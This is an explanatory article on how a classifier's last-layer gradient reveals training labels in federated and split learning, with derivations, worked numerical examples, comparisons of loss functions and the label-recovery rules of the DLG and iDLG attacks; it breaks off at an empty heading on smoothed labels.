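# Why the last-layer gradient of a classifier reveals its training labels

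## Classifiers, gradients and who sees them in shared training

Label leakage from gradients is the recovery of a classifier's training labels from its gradients. The labels are the correct answers attached to the training examples, and the gradients are the numbers used to adjust the classifier as it learns. Leakage is mainly a problem when several organisations or devices train one model together by exchanging gradients while keeping their data to themselves. In the usual kind of classifier, the last layer's gradient depends so directly on the label that an observer can often work out the label from it with little more than arithmetic. Most people in the field long thought that exchanging gradients was harmless.

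### A classifier with three classes

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, spam and not spam. A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a much smaller example in which a picture shows a cat, a chicken or a dog.

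In a neural network the picture passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that enters the last layer is the *features*, h. Suppose there are four of them. The *final linear layer* holds a table of weights W, with one row per class and one column per feature (here 3 × 4 = 12 weights), and a bias b for each class. It multiplies the features by each class's row of weights, adds up the products and adds the bias:

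z = Wh + b

The results are the *logits*, one raw score per class. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, so a further step, *softmax*, converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and the *prediction* p is (0.21, 0.69, 0.10), which gives chicken a probability of 69%.

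The correct answer must have the same shape as the prediction so that training can compare them. The *one-hot label* y is a vector with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere, so a chicken is (0, 1, 0). Numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 instead would put a chicken halfway between a cat and a dog. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how bad the prediction was. With a one-hot label, it is −log of the probability the classifier assigned to the true class. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, about 2.30.

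Training means changing the weights so that the loss falls. The *gradient* lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. It therefore has the same shape as the weights: the *last-layer gradient* of the three-class classifier is another 3 × 4 table with one row per class, and the *bias gradient* is a list of three numbers. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient:

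new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the *learning rate*. With η = 0.1, a weight whose gradient is −0.5 goes up by 0.05. For one example, the last-layer weight gradient is the prediction minus the one-hot label, times the features. In practice, people average the gradient over a *batch* of examples before taking the step. The average has as many entries as a single gradient, so a batch of 32 pictures still gives 12 weight entries and 3 bias entries, with 32 labels mixed into them.

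When a company trains on its own data and its own machines, nobody outside sees any of this. Shared training changes that.

### Federated learning: one gradient, or many steps at once

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced *federated learning* in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. The photos people take and the text they type make good training data, but much of it is too private or too large to upload. Ordinary phone use also produces the labels. The next word a person types is the label for a model that predicts next words, and a photo gets its label when the owner shares or deletes it. A server keeps the model, the phones (*clients*) keep the data, and training proceeds in rounds.

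The simpler of their two schemes is *FedSGD*. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights w. Client k runs all its nₖ examples through the model, calculates the average gradient gₖ and uploads it. The server then weights each client's gradient by its share of the n examples in that round and takes one step:

w ← w − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

The server sends the weights to the clients, and each client sends back one gradient with an entry for every weight in the model, including those in the last layer. The pictures and labels stay on the phone. The server also needs nₖ to weight the gradients, so it knows how many examples each one was computed from.

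FedSGD needs many rounds, and phones upload slowly. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and treated the computation on the phone as negligible. Their second scheme, *FedAvg*, therefore has each client do more work per upload. The client splits its data into batches of size B, takes a gradient step on each, goes through its data E times and sends the resulting weights to the server, which averages them with the other clients' weights. A client with nₖ examples takes E·nₖ/B steps per round. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, each model was trained for 20 passes over 600 examples in batches of 50, which is 240 steps. FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

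The two schemes differ a good deal in what an observer sees. *SoK* (Du, Hu et al., 2024), a survey of attacks on shared gradients, points out that under FedAvg the server never receives a gradient. It can only subtract the weights it sent from the weights it got back. If the client uses plain gradient descent, the difference is −η times the sum of all its gradients, 240 of them in the example. Each gradient comes from a slightly different model, because the weights change after every step, and the server sees only the first and last models.

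### Split learning: an advertiser and a media platform

In the European Union's (2025) terms, federated learning on phones is *horizontal*, meaning that every client holds the same kinds of information about different people or things. In the *vertical* case, the parties hold different information about the same people. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. A media platform shows a company's advertisements and charges for each conversion, such as a click that leads to a purchase. The platform has the users' viewing records, and the company knows who bought because the purchase happens on its own website. Training a model to predict purchases from viewing requires both, but neither side wants to share its data.

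*Split learning* lets them train it anyway. They cut a neural network in two, and the platform computes the lower layers while the advertiser computes the upper ones. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, who worked out several such arrangements for hospitals, call the place where the client's part ends the *cut layer*. Before training, the two parties run a private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the users they have in common, and line up their records. A training step then goes like this:

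1. The platform runs a batch of users' viewing records through its lower layers and sends the advertiser the outputs of the cut layer, one row of numbers per user.
2. The advertiser runs these rows through the upper layers, gets a prediction for each user and computes the loss against its purchase labels.
3. The advertiser works backwards from the loss, finds the gradients for its own layers and updates them.
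4. It also computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the cut-layer outputs and sends that back, again one row per user.
5. The platform continues the backward pass through its own layers and updates them.

The platform keeps its viewing records and the advertiser keeps its purchase labels, but in step 4 the advertiser sends back a separate gradient row for each user. A FedSGD client averages its gradient over all its examples before uploading it. The advertiser can't do this, because the platform needs the derivative for each user's activations to finish its backward pass. The platform also knows which user each row belongs to, because the parties matched their records beforehand.

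*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant with many feature holders and one label holder, which sends each feature holder the gradient for its own activations. Vepakomma and colleagues also proposed a U-shaped network for cases where the labels are as sensitive as patients' disease status. The data owner keeps the first layers, the last layers and the labels, and an outside server computes only the middle layers. The data owner still has to send gradients to the server.

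Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), most of them engineers at Pinterest, report in *Privacy Preserving Conversion Modeling in Data Clean Room* that some advertisers hesitate to share conversion data. The researchers ruled out standard split learning, partly because the gradients for individual examples could reveal the labels.

### Observers and what they know

In federated learning the obvious observer is the server, which receives every client's gradient unless the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum. *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning* (Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues, 2022) adds an eavesdropper on an unsecured connection and an intruder with partial access to a user's device. Gradients can matter even to the intruder because some applications train on data as it arrives and never store it, which leaves only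 the model and possibly the gradients to steal. In systems with no server, devices pass gradients directly to their neighbours, and any neighbour can spy on them, as *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) notes. When there is a server, an ordinary client sees less. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a participant can observe the global model, but only the server can inspect individual clients' updates. In split learning the observer is the other party, here the platform.

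Most of the research assumes an *honest-but-curious* observer, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server could also tamper with the model it sends out, though Du and colleagues think clients would easily notice.

Wainakh and colleagues separate three levels of knowledge:

- The observer has the gradient alone. This fits an eavesdropper, or an intruder with limited access to a device.
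- The observer has the gradient and the model, meaning its architecture and current weights. A server has both as a matter of course. It can feed inputs of its own into the model and look at the gradients they produce.
- The observer also has auxiliary data, examples of the same classes as the client's.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the third level is. Wainakh and colleagues call it common, because labelled data is expensive and developers often begin with public datasets. Du and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the server knows a client's data distribution, since clients don't have to disclose it, but they grant that a server might approximate it from open datasets. How realistic this is probably depends on the task, since public pictures of faces are easier to find than scans of a rare disease. Du and colleagues also assume that a server does not normally know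 the clients' learning rate or number of local passes. That seems too strict for FedAvg as McMahan and colleagues described it, where all clients use the same values.

The platform in split learning doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels. It cannot see the advertiser's upper layers, but it knows its own layers, the activations it sent and who each row belongs to. It can also make a fair guess at the overall proportions of the labels, because conversion rates rarely exceed 30%, according to Li, Sun and colleagues.

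### Sensitive labels and the belief that gradients were safe

A label can be the most private part of an example. When hospitals train a diagnostic model together, the label is the patient's disease, and European law puts medical data in a special category with stricter rules. Wainakh and colleagues point out that some medical data comes straight from patients' own phones. A client is then a single person, and a recovered label may be that person's diagnosis. In the advertising case, the label records whether a particular user bought the product, which matters for both the user's privacy and the advertiser's competitive position. Even *label presence*, whether a class occurs at all among the examples behind a gradient, can be sensitive, and *label count*, the number of examples in each class, is more so.

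Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people had long believed gradients were safe to share. This seemed reasonable because a gradient is a long list of small numbers that looks nothing like a photograph or a medical record. McMahan and colleagues had argued more carefully that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. This is true, but an update can contain far less information than the data and still contain the labels. McMahan and colleagues also warned, in a footnote, of one case where the gradient reveals the data. If a model's input only marks which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user has typed.

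Zhu and colleagues then went further and reconstructed training examples from a shared gradient. They started with random noise for both the input and the label, computed the gradient this dummy example produced, and adjusted the dummy until its gradient matched the shared one. The resulting image was nearly identical to the original, and for text the method recovered most of the original sentence.

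Official advice has since become more cautious. In *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a post from the US standards agency NIST and the UK government's data-ethics centre, Joseph Near and his co-authors write that model updates may at first appear to convey nothing about the underlying data, then show pictures that researchers extracted from them. The European Union advises against assuming that the exchanged data is anonymous, but notes that reconstruction is complicated and may not be possible in most cases. Du and colleagues came to a similar view after testing the attacks under practical conditions. In their tests, reconstruction worked only early in training, and even simple measures such as rounding the gradients to fewer digits prevented it.

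But those doubts are mostly about recovering inputs, and a label contains much less information than an input. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, found that the matching method of Zhu and colleagues did not consistently recover the correct labels. They also found that searching for the labels was unnecessary, because for any differentiable model trained with cross-entropy loss on one-hot labels, the label of a single example can be calculated from its gradient with certainty.

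## Why the last-layer gradient contains the label

Zhao and colleagues could calculate the label because the last-layer gradient has a short formula. It is the difference between the prediction and the one-hot label, multiplied by the features, and deriving it takes only the chain rule.

### From the loss to the weights

Let t be the true class, so that the loss is −log pₜ. Put in the softmax formula for pₜ and split the log of the quotient into a difference of logs:

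L = −log( exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) ) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − zₜ

Now take any one logit zⱼ and differentiate. The derivative of a log is one over its argument, times the derivative of the argument. Only one exponential in the sum contains zⱼ, and an exponential is its own derivative, so the first term gives

exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ) = pⱼ

The second term, −zₜ, gives −1 if j is the true class and 0 otherwise, which is the same as −yⱼ. Together:

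∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

The vector p − y is the *residual*. The prediction p depends only on the input and the weights, so the label affects the calculation only by subtracting 1 from the entry for the true class.

For the weights, write out how one logit depends on them:

zⱼ = Σₘ Wⱼₘhₘ + bⱼ

The weight Wⱼₘ affects zⱼ and no other logit, and zⱼ rises hₘ times as fast as Wⱼₘ does. The bias bⱼ also affects only zⱼ, at the same rate as itself. So

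∂L/∂Wⱼₘ = (pⱼ − yⱼ)hₘ

∂L/∂bⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

In matrix form, the last-layer gradient is (p − y)hᵀ, where hᵀ is the feature vector written as a row, and the bias gradient is the residual p − y.

In the last layer's gradient, each class has its own row, but the lower layers get their gradients from the residual only after the weights have mixed its entries. Zhang and Chow (2024), in *GDBR*, write the gradient with respect to the features as Wᵀ(p − y), so each feature's gradient is a different weighted sum of the residual's entries. Backpropagation to layers further down multiplies this by more weights.

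### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has three classes and three features, with no bias to begin with (b = 0) and these weights:

- class 1: (0, 1, 1)
- class 2: (1, 0, 0)
- class 3: (2, −1, −1)

An example arrives with features h = (1, 0, 2), and its true class is the second. The logits are (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the prediction is p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The classifier prefers class 1 and is wrong, at a loss of −log 0.245 = 1.41. Subtracting the one-hot label (0, 1, 0) gives the residual (0.665, −0.755, 0.090), and multiplying each entry by the features gives the gradient:

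| | feature 1 | feature 2 | feature 3 | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class 1 | 0.665 | 0 | 1.330 | 0.665 |
| class 2 (true) | −0.755 | 0 | −1.510 | −0.755 |
| class 3 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

A FedSGD client with a single example would upload these twelve numbers for its last layer. Anyone who sees them can recover the features by dividing a row of weight gradients by the bias gradient at its end. Row 1 gives (0.665, 0, 1.330) / 0.665 = (1, 0, 2), and the other two rows give the same answer.

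For any loss, not only softmax with cross-entropy, a weight's gradient is the logit's gradient times the feature, and the bias gradient is the logit's gradient alone, so dividing the first by the second gives the feature. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) states as a lemma that, for any fully connected layer with a bias, one non-zero bias gradient is enough to determine the layer's input uniquely. If the classifier has no hidden layers, that input is the image itself, so the division gives its pixels.

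Eloul, Silavong and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning by using Mixing Gradients*, explain the weakness by counting equations and unknowns. With n features and C classes, one example's last-layer gradient gives nC + C equations for n + C unknowns, which are the features and the label entries. In the example here, that gives twelve equations for six unknowns. The count is less favourable to an observer when the client averages the gradient over a batch, because each further example adds unknowns but no equations.

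### What the gradient of one example looks like

The residual always sums to zero because the prediction and the one-hot label each sum to 1. This also follows from the softmax itself. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, so the loss is unchanged too, and its derivatives with respect to the logits must sum to zero. Each column of the weight gradient sums to zero for the same reason. If a client withheld the true class's row, anyone with the other rows could therefore recover it by negating their sum.

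The matrix also has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, here (1, 0, 2). *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the matrix as a column vector times a row vector, and traces much of the leakage in federated learning to this structure. The column vector is the residual and the row vector is the features. A zero feature produces a column of zeros in the matrix, so an observer can see which features were inactive without dividing.

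Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 as long as the logits are finite. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the residual's entry for the true class lies between −1 and 0 and that every other entry lies between 0 and 1. So exactly one entry is negative, and its position is the label. This holds at any stage of training, for any architecture below the last layer, and whether or not the classifier was right.

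The true class also has the largest entry in absolute value. Its size is 1 − pₜ, the sum of all the other entries (0.755 = 0.665 + 0.090). Sun and colleagues use this to find which classes a client has trained on, by looking for rows of significantly larger magnitude. The difference in size depends on the classifier. An untrained one with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the true row has a coefficient of about −0.9 and is nine times the size of any other. In the worked example the margin is only 0.755 to 0.665. The two largest sizes tie when there are just two classes, or when the classifier puts all its probability on one wrong class. In the second case, the gradient has only two non-zero rows, equal and opposite. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, found such extreme predictions in randomly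 initialised networks.

The rule about signs has an exception because computers round numbers. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that standard software rounds the true class's entry to exactly zero when the classifier is very confident in the right answer. The software computes this entry as pₜ − 1, and once pₜ is close enough to 1 it rounds to 1. The other entries remain nonzero because computers store small positive numbers accurately. With 32-bit numbers, the true class's entry becomes zero when the other classes' total probability falls to about six parts in a hundred million. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, this happens when pₜ is about 99.6%, which a trained classifier can easily reach.

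In one example from Barron and colleagues, the logits are (9, −9, −9) and the first class is the true one. The exact residual is about (−3, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸, but the standard functions return zero in the first position. An observer looking for a negative entry would find none, but could still identify the true class because it is the only one with a zero. They wanted to fix instabilities in training, and their corrected functions compute the small negative number directly, which also restores the sign.

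If the entire gradient is zero, an outside observer can tell that the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 1, but not which class that was. Wang and colleagues treat this case as easy because a zero gradient means that the prediction equals the label, and their code outputs the model's prediction. But the observer doesn't have the prediction and can't recover the features needed to compute it from a zero gradient.

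### Why training needs the label in the gradient

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so a negative entry in the residual raises a logit and a positive one lowers it. Training has to raise the true class's logit and lower the others, so the label's presence in the gradient is not a flaw in the loss, or at least not one that could be removed without a drawback.

In the worked example, take one step with a learning rate of 0.1. The logits of the same example change through the weights and through the bias, and the combined effect is

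new z = z − η(h·h + 1)(p − y)

Here h·h = 1 + 0 + 4 = 5, so the logits move by 0.6 times the residual, from (2, 1, 0) to about (1.60, 1.45, −0.05). The probability of the true class rises from 0.245 to 0.420, and the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.87. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that each wrong class loses score in proportion to the probability it had, so the score of class 1 falls by about 0.40 and that of class 3 by only about 0.05.

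The formula is unusually clean because of the pairing of softmax with cross-entropy. Raising a logit changes the softmax probabilities in a slightly complicated way:

∂pₜ/∂zₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) and ∂pₜ/∂zⱼ = −pₜpⱼ for every other class j

The derivative of −log pₜ with respect to pₜ is −1/pₜ. Multiplying this by the derivative of pₜ with respect to each logit cancels the factor pₜ, which leaves pₜ − 1 for the true class and pⱼ for every other class j.

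Zhang's (2025) doctoral thesis on gradient leakage, *Unveiling the Shadows*, traces the cancellation to the *exponential family*, the probability distributions of the form exp(η·T(x) − A(η) + B(x)). Here η is the parameter, T(x) is the part of the data that matters for estimating η, and A(η) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The derivative of A is the expected value of T(x), so the gradient of the negative log-likelihood is always the expected value of T(x) minus its observed value. In classification, η is the logits, T(x) is the one-hot label, and the expected value is the softmax prediction. The same rule gives "prediction minus observed value" in ordinary linear regression.

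Zhang concludes that the pairing saves computation but opens a "backdoor" for recovering labels. This suggests that a different loss might prevent the recovery, so other losses are worth checking.

### Other losses

**Sigmoid with binary cross-entropy.** Some classifiers let several labels apply at once, such as the tags "beach", "dog" and "sunset" on one photo. Such a classifier computes each tag's probability by applying the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to its logit z, and adds up a separate cross-entropy for each tag. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) works through the derivative. The derivative of the loss with respect to the probability is (σ(z) − y)/(σ(z)(1 − σ(z))), and the derivative of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Their product, the derivative of the loss with respect to z, is σ(z) − y.

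Each output has its own residual, which is negative if the tag applies and positive if it doesn't. The residuals no longer have to sum to zero, and any number of them can be negative. With logits (2, 1, 0) and only the second tag true, the gradient is (0.881, −0.269, 0.500). If the third tag also applies, the last entry becomes −0.500. An observer can read the whole set of tags from the signs, which is more than a softmax classifier reveals. In a spam filter with a single output, the sign of the one residual likewise reveals the label.

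**Focal loss** is a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right, which helps when some classes are rare. It multiplies −log pₜ by (1 − pₜ) raised to a power γ. Zhang shows that the gradient with respect to the logits is the ordinary residual times a factor that is never negative. With γ = 2, the factor is 1.09 in the worked example and drops to about 0.03 once the true class has a probability of 0.9, so the gradient gets smaller but its signs stay the same.

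**Squared error on the logits.** Without a softmax, the loss is Σₖ (zₖ − yₖ)², and its derivative with respect to zⱼ is 2(zⱼ − yⱼ). This loss pulls the true logit towards 1 and the wrong ones towards 0, so a wrong class whose logit is already below 0 has a negative gradient, and gradient descent raises that logit. Cross-entropy instead keeps driving the wrong logits down. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) adds a squared term to cross-entropy to keep them steady.

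The sign rule fails in the worked example under squared error. With logits (2, 1, 0) and class 2 true, the gradient is (4, 0, 0), and the true class's entry is zero because its logit is exactly 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every logit leaves the softmax prediction and the cross-entropy gradient unchanged, but the squared-error gradient becomes (3, −1, −1). Classes 2 and 3 then have identical entries, so neither sign nor size distinguishes the true class from the wrong one.

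**Squared error on the softmax outputs.** The loss is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)², and the derivatives of softmax no longer cancel. Working them through gives

∂L/∂zⱼ = 2pⱼ(pⱼ − yⱼ − S), where S = Σₖ pₖ(pₖ − yₖ)

The true class's entry is always negative, but wrong classes can have negative entries too. In the worked example the gradient is (0.531, −0.500, −0.032), and class 3 has a negative entry even though it is a wrong class. The most negative entry can also belong to a wrong class. If the classifier gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.001 and 0.099 and the second class is true, the entries are about 0.146, −0.004 and −0.143, so the most negative one belongs to class 3. The sign is reliable only with two classes, because the entries sum to zero and the wrong class's entry must therefore be positive.

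This example also shows why people rarely train classifiers with squared error. The classifier is badly wrong about the second class, but the gradient on that logit is only −0.004, compared with −0.999 under cross-entropy. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) compares the two losses in a simplified setting and finds an extra factor proportional to p(1 − p) under squared error, where p is the probability of the true class. This factor is close to zero when the classifier is confidently wrong, which slows learning.

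For the logits (2, 1, 0) with the second class true, the five gradients compare as follows:

| Loss | Gradient for logit j | In the example | Which entries are negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | pⱼ − yⱼ | (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) | the true class only |
| Softmax, focal loss (γ = 2) | positive factor × (pⱼ − yⱼ) | (0.726, −0.824, 0.098) | the true class only |
| Sigmoids, binary cross-entropy | σ(zⱼ) − yⱼ | (0.881, −0.269, 0.500) | every class whose label is 1 |
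| Squared error on logits | 2(zⱼ − yⱼ) | (4, 0, 0) | any class whose logit is below its target |
| Squared error on softmax outputs | 2pⱼ(pⱼ − yⱼ − S) | (0.531, −0.500, −0.032) | the true class, sometimes others |

Eloul and colleagues recommend squared error as a protection for this reason, and in their tests it lowered accuracy only slightly. Their argument is mainly about batches, where cross-entropy keeps examples of different classes fairly separate in the averaged gradient, while squared error mixes them. For a single example, the protection is much weaker than it appears from the table.

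### Dependence, calculation and calculation from the gradient alone

Much of the confusion about label leakage comes from conflating three claims: that the gradient depends on the label, that an observer can calculate the label from the gradient, and that an observer can do so from the gradient alone.

The gradient depends on the label for all five losses, and for practically any loss used to train a model on labels, but that dependence alone isn't enough to recover the label. Suppose a model predicts a patient's blood pressure with squared error, and the bias gradient is −10. Half of that is the prediction minus the true value, so the true value is 5 units above the prediction. An observer who doesn't know the prediction can tell how far off it was, but can't work out the patient's blood pressure.

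To calculate the label, an observer generally needs the prediction as well. Zhang and Chow rearrange the residual into

y = p − (gradient with respect to the logits)

and note that an observer must know or estimate p to use it. For a single example and a last layer with a bias, the missing piece is easy to get if the observer has the model. In the worked example:

1. Divide a row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient, which gives the features (1, 0, 2).
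2. Run the features through the last layer's weights, which gives the logits (2, 1, 0).
3. Apply softmax, which gives p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090).
4. Subtract the bias gradient, which gives (0, 1, 0).

The method doesn't use the sign rule, and it works just as well for smoothed or mixed labels, which aren't one-hot. It also works for squared error. If the loss is on the logits, the label is z minus half the bias gradient, or (2, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0). If the loss is on the softmax outputs, the observer can compute the gradient for each possible class and see which one matches. Only one will, because no two classes give the same gradient. *SSGD* (2020) makes a similar point about a single neuron with squared error, where the division gives the input and solving the remaining equation gives the label. So for one example, replacing cross-entropy with squared error removes the sign shortcut,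 but the label can still be calculated. The calculation requires the weights, which a federated server already has.

If the last layer has no bias, the observer knows each row of its gradient only as the features times an unknown number. Wang and colleagues therefore write the features as λ times a row of the gradient and try different values of λ. Each value gives a set of features, a prediction and a candidate label. They prove that the entries of every candidate sum to 1, so the only general test left is that no entry may be negative. Many candidates can pass that test. In one of their examples with a smoothed label, every λ from −2.00 to −1.33 gave a valid label for the same gradient. Even with the gradient and the full model, the observer can't tell which is correct without knowing what kind of label to expect.

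One-hot labels are far more restrictive. In the worked example without the bias gradients, only the correct scale gives a label with no negative entries. Wang and colleagues say that this can happen with one-hot labels but is not guaranteed, and that an observer usually needs to know more about the labels.

An observer can calculate the label from the gradient alone only in special cases, including the standard choice of softmax with cross-entropy. If the label is one-hot and the gradient comes from one example, the label is the class whose entry in the bias gradient is negative. The observer doesn't need the weights, the features or any data of their own, so an eavesdropper who intercepts one upload can do this as easily as the server. But the observer must know which loss the client used and which row stands for which class. Sigmoid outputs with binary cross-entropy are equally exposed.

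Without a bias gradient, the observer has to infer the signs of the residual from the rows of the weight gradient, which also depend on the features. Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* that common activation functions such as sigmoid and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produce features that are never negative. Each row then has the sign of its residual entry, so only the true class's row has a negative sum. If some features are negative, a row's sum can have the opposite sign from its residual entry. For example, changing the features from (1, 0, 2) to (−3, 0, 2) with the same residual makes the true class's row (2.265, 0, −1.510), which has a positive sum, while the other two rows have negative sums.

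## Reading the label of a single example

Zhu and colleagues' 2019 method, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG), reconstructs training examples by searching for the input and the label together, without using the last layer's formula.

### Searching for the label and the input together

DLG needs the shared gradient and the model's weights. A class number can't change gradually, so the method starts with one random number per class and applies a softmax to get a provisional label. It then adjusts this label and the input together to reduce the squared distance between the gradient they produce and the shared one, summed over all layers. Zhu and colleagues allowed 1,200 steps per image.

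This procedure does not guarantee the right label. The distance is a single sum over every weight in the network, and the search can get stuck on a pair that fits only moderately well. Even a perfect fit can be wrong. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, found that a two-class network can have "twin data", a different input that produces the same gradient as the real one. They think this partly explains why DLG depends so heavily on its random starting point. When Zhao, Luo and Ding (2024), in *Deep Leakage from Model in Federated Learning*, reran DLG on fifty images, it recovered 64% of them.

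Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen's improved version, iDLG, calculates the label from the last layer first and then searches only for the input. They compared the two methods on three collections of pictures with LeNet, a small image network. They ran each method 1,000 times with freshly initialised weights and 300 search steps per run. Zhao and colleagues report how often each method got the label right:

| Pictures | Classes | DLG | iDLG |
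|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 10 | 89.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 100 | 83.3% | 100% |
| LFW, faces of named people | 5,749 | 79.1% | 100% |

The last column matches the formula's prediction, so it mostly confirms that the arithmetic works on real gradients. The DLG column is more surprising, because a search that made no special use of the last layer still found the right person among 5,749 about four times out of five.

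iDLG's accuracy was not always 100%. Wang and colleagues tested it on a larger network, ResNet50, with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. It identified every label correctly on CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on ImageNet, but only 95.6% on Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs with 17 classes. The errors come from a weakness in one of the rules for reading the label.

### Three rules

The simplest rule takes the index of the negative entry in the bias gradient as the label. It works whatever the features are, but only if the last layer has a bias and the client sends the bias gradient.

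If the bias gradient is unavailable and no feature is negative, an observer can find the label by looking for the row of the weight gradient with a negative sum. *CENSOR* (2025), a paper on defending against reconstruction, still describes this as a standard first step in such attacks. If all the features are zero, the weight gradient is also zero, and only the bias gradient reveals the label.

The general rule in iDLG requires neither a bias nor non-negative features. Multiply two rows of the weight gradient entry by entry and add up the products, which gives their inner product. Both rows are multiples of the same features, so the result is

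(residual of one class) × (residual of the other class) × (h·h)

Since h·h is positive, the sign of the inner product of two rows depends only on their residuals. Only the true class has a negative residual, so its row has a negative inner product with every other row, while the rows of any two wrong classes have a positive inner product.

The rule also works when the row sums are misleading, as they are if the features in the worked example change to (−3, 0, 2). The inner products are then −6.53 for classes 1 and 2, −0.88 for classes 2 and 3, and 0.78 for classes 1 and 3. Only class 2, the true one, has negative inner products with both others.

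An observer needs only the inner products with any one row. Their signs sort the classes into two groups, and the true class is the only one in its group.

### Two classes and no bias

With only two classes, each group contains one row. The two rows are exact opposites, so the inner-product rule can't distinguish the true class's row from the other.

When a classifier has no bias and its features can be negative, no rule can always recover the label from this layer's weights and gradient alone. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) for class 1 and (0, 0) for class 2, and an example of class 1 has features (2, −1). The logits are (1, 0), the prediction is (0.731, 0.269) and the residual is (−0.269, 0.269), so the rows of the gradient are (−0.538, 0.269) and (0.538, −0.269). An example of class 2 with features (−2, 1) has logits (−1, 0), prediction (0.269, 0.731) and residual (0.269, −0.269), which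 give the same gradient. This happens for any weights in a two-class classifier without a bias, because flipping the sign of all the features swaps the two probabilities.

Telling the two examples apart takes more information. If the features can't be negative, the second example is impossible, and Zhu and Blaschko read the label from the sign under this condition. Text classifiers built on the language model BERT usually don't meet it, because they apply tanh, which can be negative, just before the last layer. The lower layers can also help, since their gradients start from Wᵀ(p − y), which has opposite signs in the two cases. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), who introduced the text reconstruction method *LAMP*, note that with two classes an observer can try both labels.

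The misses on Flowers-17 have the same cause, even though there are 17 classes. When a randomly initialised network puts practically all its probability on one wrong class, the gradient has two opposite rows and fifteen rows close to zero. Wang and colleagues call this a systematic error that no current algorithm can solve, which seems too pessimistic. A bias gradient would identify the true class, because its entry for that class is −1. The row sums should also identify it in a standard ResNet, which averages ReLU outputs just before its last layer and so has no negative features there.

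### Very confident predictions

Rounding causes a different problem when the classifier is almost certain of the right answer. The true class's residual rounds to exactly zero, so the negative entry and the negative row sum disappear, and only the all-zero row identifies the true class.

The inner-product rule still works when the true label's row is all zeros, because Zhao and colleagues require products "less than or equal to zero". That row's inner product with every other row is zero, so it passes the test. With three or more classes, the rows for the wrong classes fail because their products with each other are positive. A program that required strictly negative products would find no label.

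With two classes and no bias, the rounding reveals a label that can't be read from the exact gradient. The two rows of the exact gradient are opposites, but after rounding, the true class's row is all zeros and the other row isn't.

The empty row is a less reliable sign when there are many classes. According to Barron and colleagues, a wrong class's row also rounds to zero if its logit is about 88 or more below the true one, which leaves the observer with several empty rows to choose from. If this happens to all the wrong classes, every row is empty and the gradient doesn't reveal the label.

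Such confidence does occur in training. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock). Without a penalty on large weights, the networks kept scaling up their logits after fitting all the training data, until the true class's gradient was zero for a large fraction of the examples. Those were small artificial tasks, and a federated client that trains a large model for a few rounds on fresh data is less likely to get that far.

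### Smoothed and mixed labels

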